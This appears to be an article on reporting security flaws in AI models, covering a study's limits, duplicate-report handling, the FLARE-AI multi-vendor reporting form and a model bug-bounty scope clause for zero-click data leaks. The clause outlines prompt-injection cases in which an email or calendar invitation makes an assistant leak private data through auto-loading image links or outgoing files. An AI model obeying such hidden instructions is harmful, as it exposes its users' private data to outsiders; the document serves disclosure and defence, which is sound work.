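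Microsoft, Google and Anthropic, which all make AI assistants, were among the 13 companies, but the study provides little evidence about leaks in those assistants because it counts published vulnerabilities. Nearly all of these are in ordinary software, and some leaks fixed on a vendor's servers never get a CVE. A leak like EchoLeak depends on how a model, a filter and a web service work together, so a search of the source code might not reveal it. AI may be better at finding the separate parts, such as a relay that forwards requests anywhere. If so, outside researchers might turn to assistants from smaller vendors, which would help those vendors' users, but nobody has measured this.

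As the vendor finds more leaks itself, more outside reports will also be duplicates. A researcher who is told that the vendor already knew about a leak can't check this, and may suspect the vendor of avoiding payment. The vendor can give the date of its internal record and the planned date of the fix. It could also pay part of the award if the flaw has stayed open for more than 90 days, which would give it a reason to promptly fix the flaws it finds.

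### One report for several companies

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The systems' forms had four to twenty required fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Eight shared or coordinated reports with other organisations, which matters because a leak can involve one company's assistant, another's model and a third's mail service. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

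FLARE-AI is an open-source form that produces one report for many recipients. The reporter first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities instead of accepting the material. The other two answers determine which questions follow. Six fields are required, and a detailed report can have up to 30. The reporter can download the finished report or send it to chosen developers, coordinators and databases in a format their software can read. The system doesn't store reports by default.

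The researchers haven't yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes. They had security researchers use early versions to report flaws they had already found, then used the feedback to improve the form. They acknowledge that attackers might target the system because it handles unfixed flaws, and that small developers may struggle to connect to it.

Easier reporting can also bring in more invalid reports. One invalid report sent to ten companies wastes seven and a half hours if each spends 45 minutes on it. The companies could avoid some of that work if the first to test a report shared its result with the others. With an unfixed zero-click leak, the details are also more likely to get out when more people receive them. The finder should start with the company that controls the exit channel, and add the model's maker if the problem seems to affect other products. The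 finder can wait until after the fix to report the leak to databases.

### A model scope clause for zero-click leaks

This clause is for the vendor of an assistant that reads email, calendars and files. It sets no minimum success rate for a reported attack because an attacker can make up for a low rate by sending more emails, although a minimum would spare triagers some repeated tests.

> We want to know about any way for an outsider to get another person's private data through our assistant while that person is using it normally, such as asking for a summary of new mail or asking a question about a shared file. The cause may be in the model, a filter, a connected service or the way we display answers. For example, an email might make the assistant put a customer's address into a picture link that loads by itself, or a calendar invitation might make it save private notes in a file that one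 of our servers then sends out. We also accept other kinds of leaks, and leaks that need a click, although we usually rate those lower. We ask you to test only with accounts, data and servers that you control, to plant made-up data, and to stop when one planted item has reached your server. If you see a real person's data, we ask you to stop, tell us and delete it. A report should include which request sets off the leak, how the data gets out, how often you tried and how often it worked. We accept leaks that work only some of the time. We also welcome reports of leaks you can't repeat and will look into them, although we may not be able to pay you. We pay once for each separate fault that we need to repair, so a new way for data to get out counts even if the wording is old, but new wording for a known way out does not. This program doesn't cover getting the assistant to say something rude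 or false, getting it to show you your own data, or showing only that it follows hidden instructions. If those instructions harm someone else, we will treat your report as a security flaw, and we ask you to tell us what that person lost.
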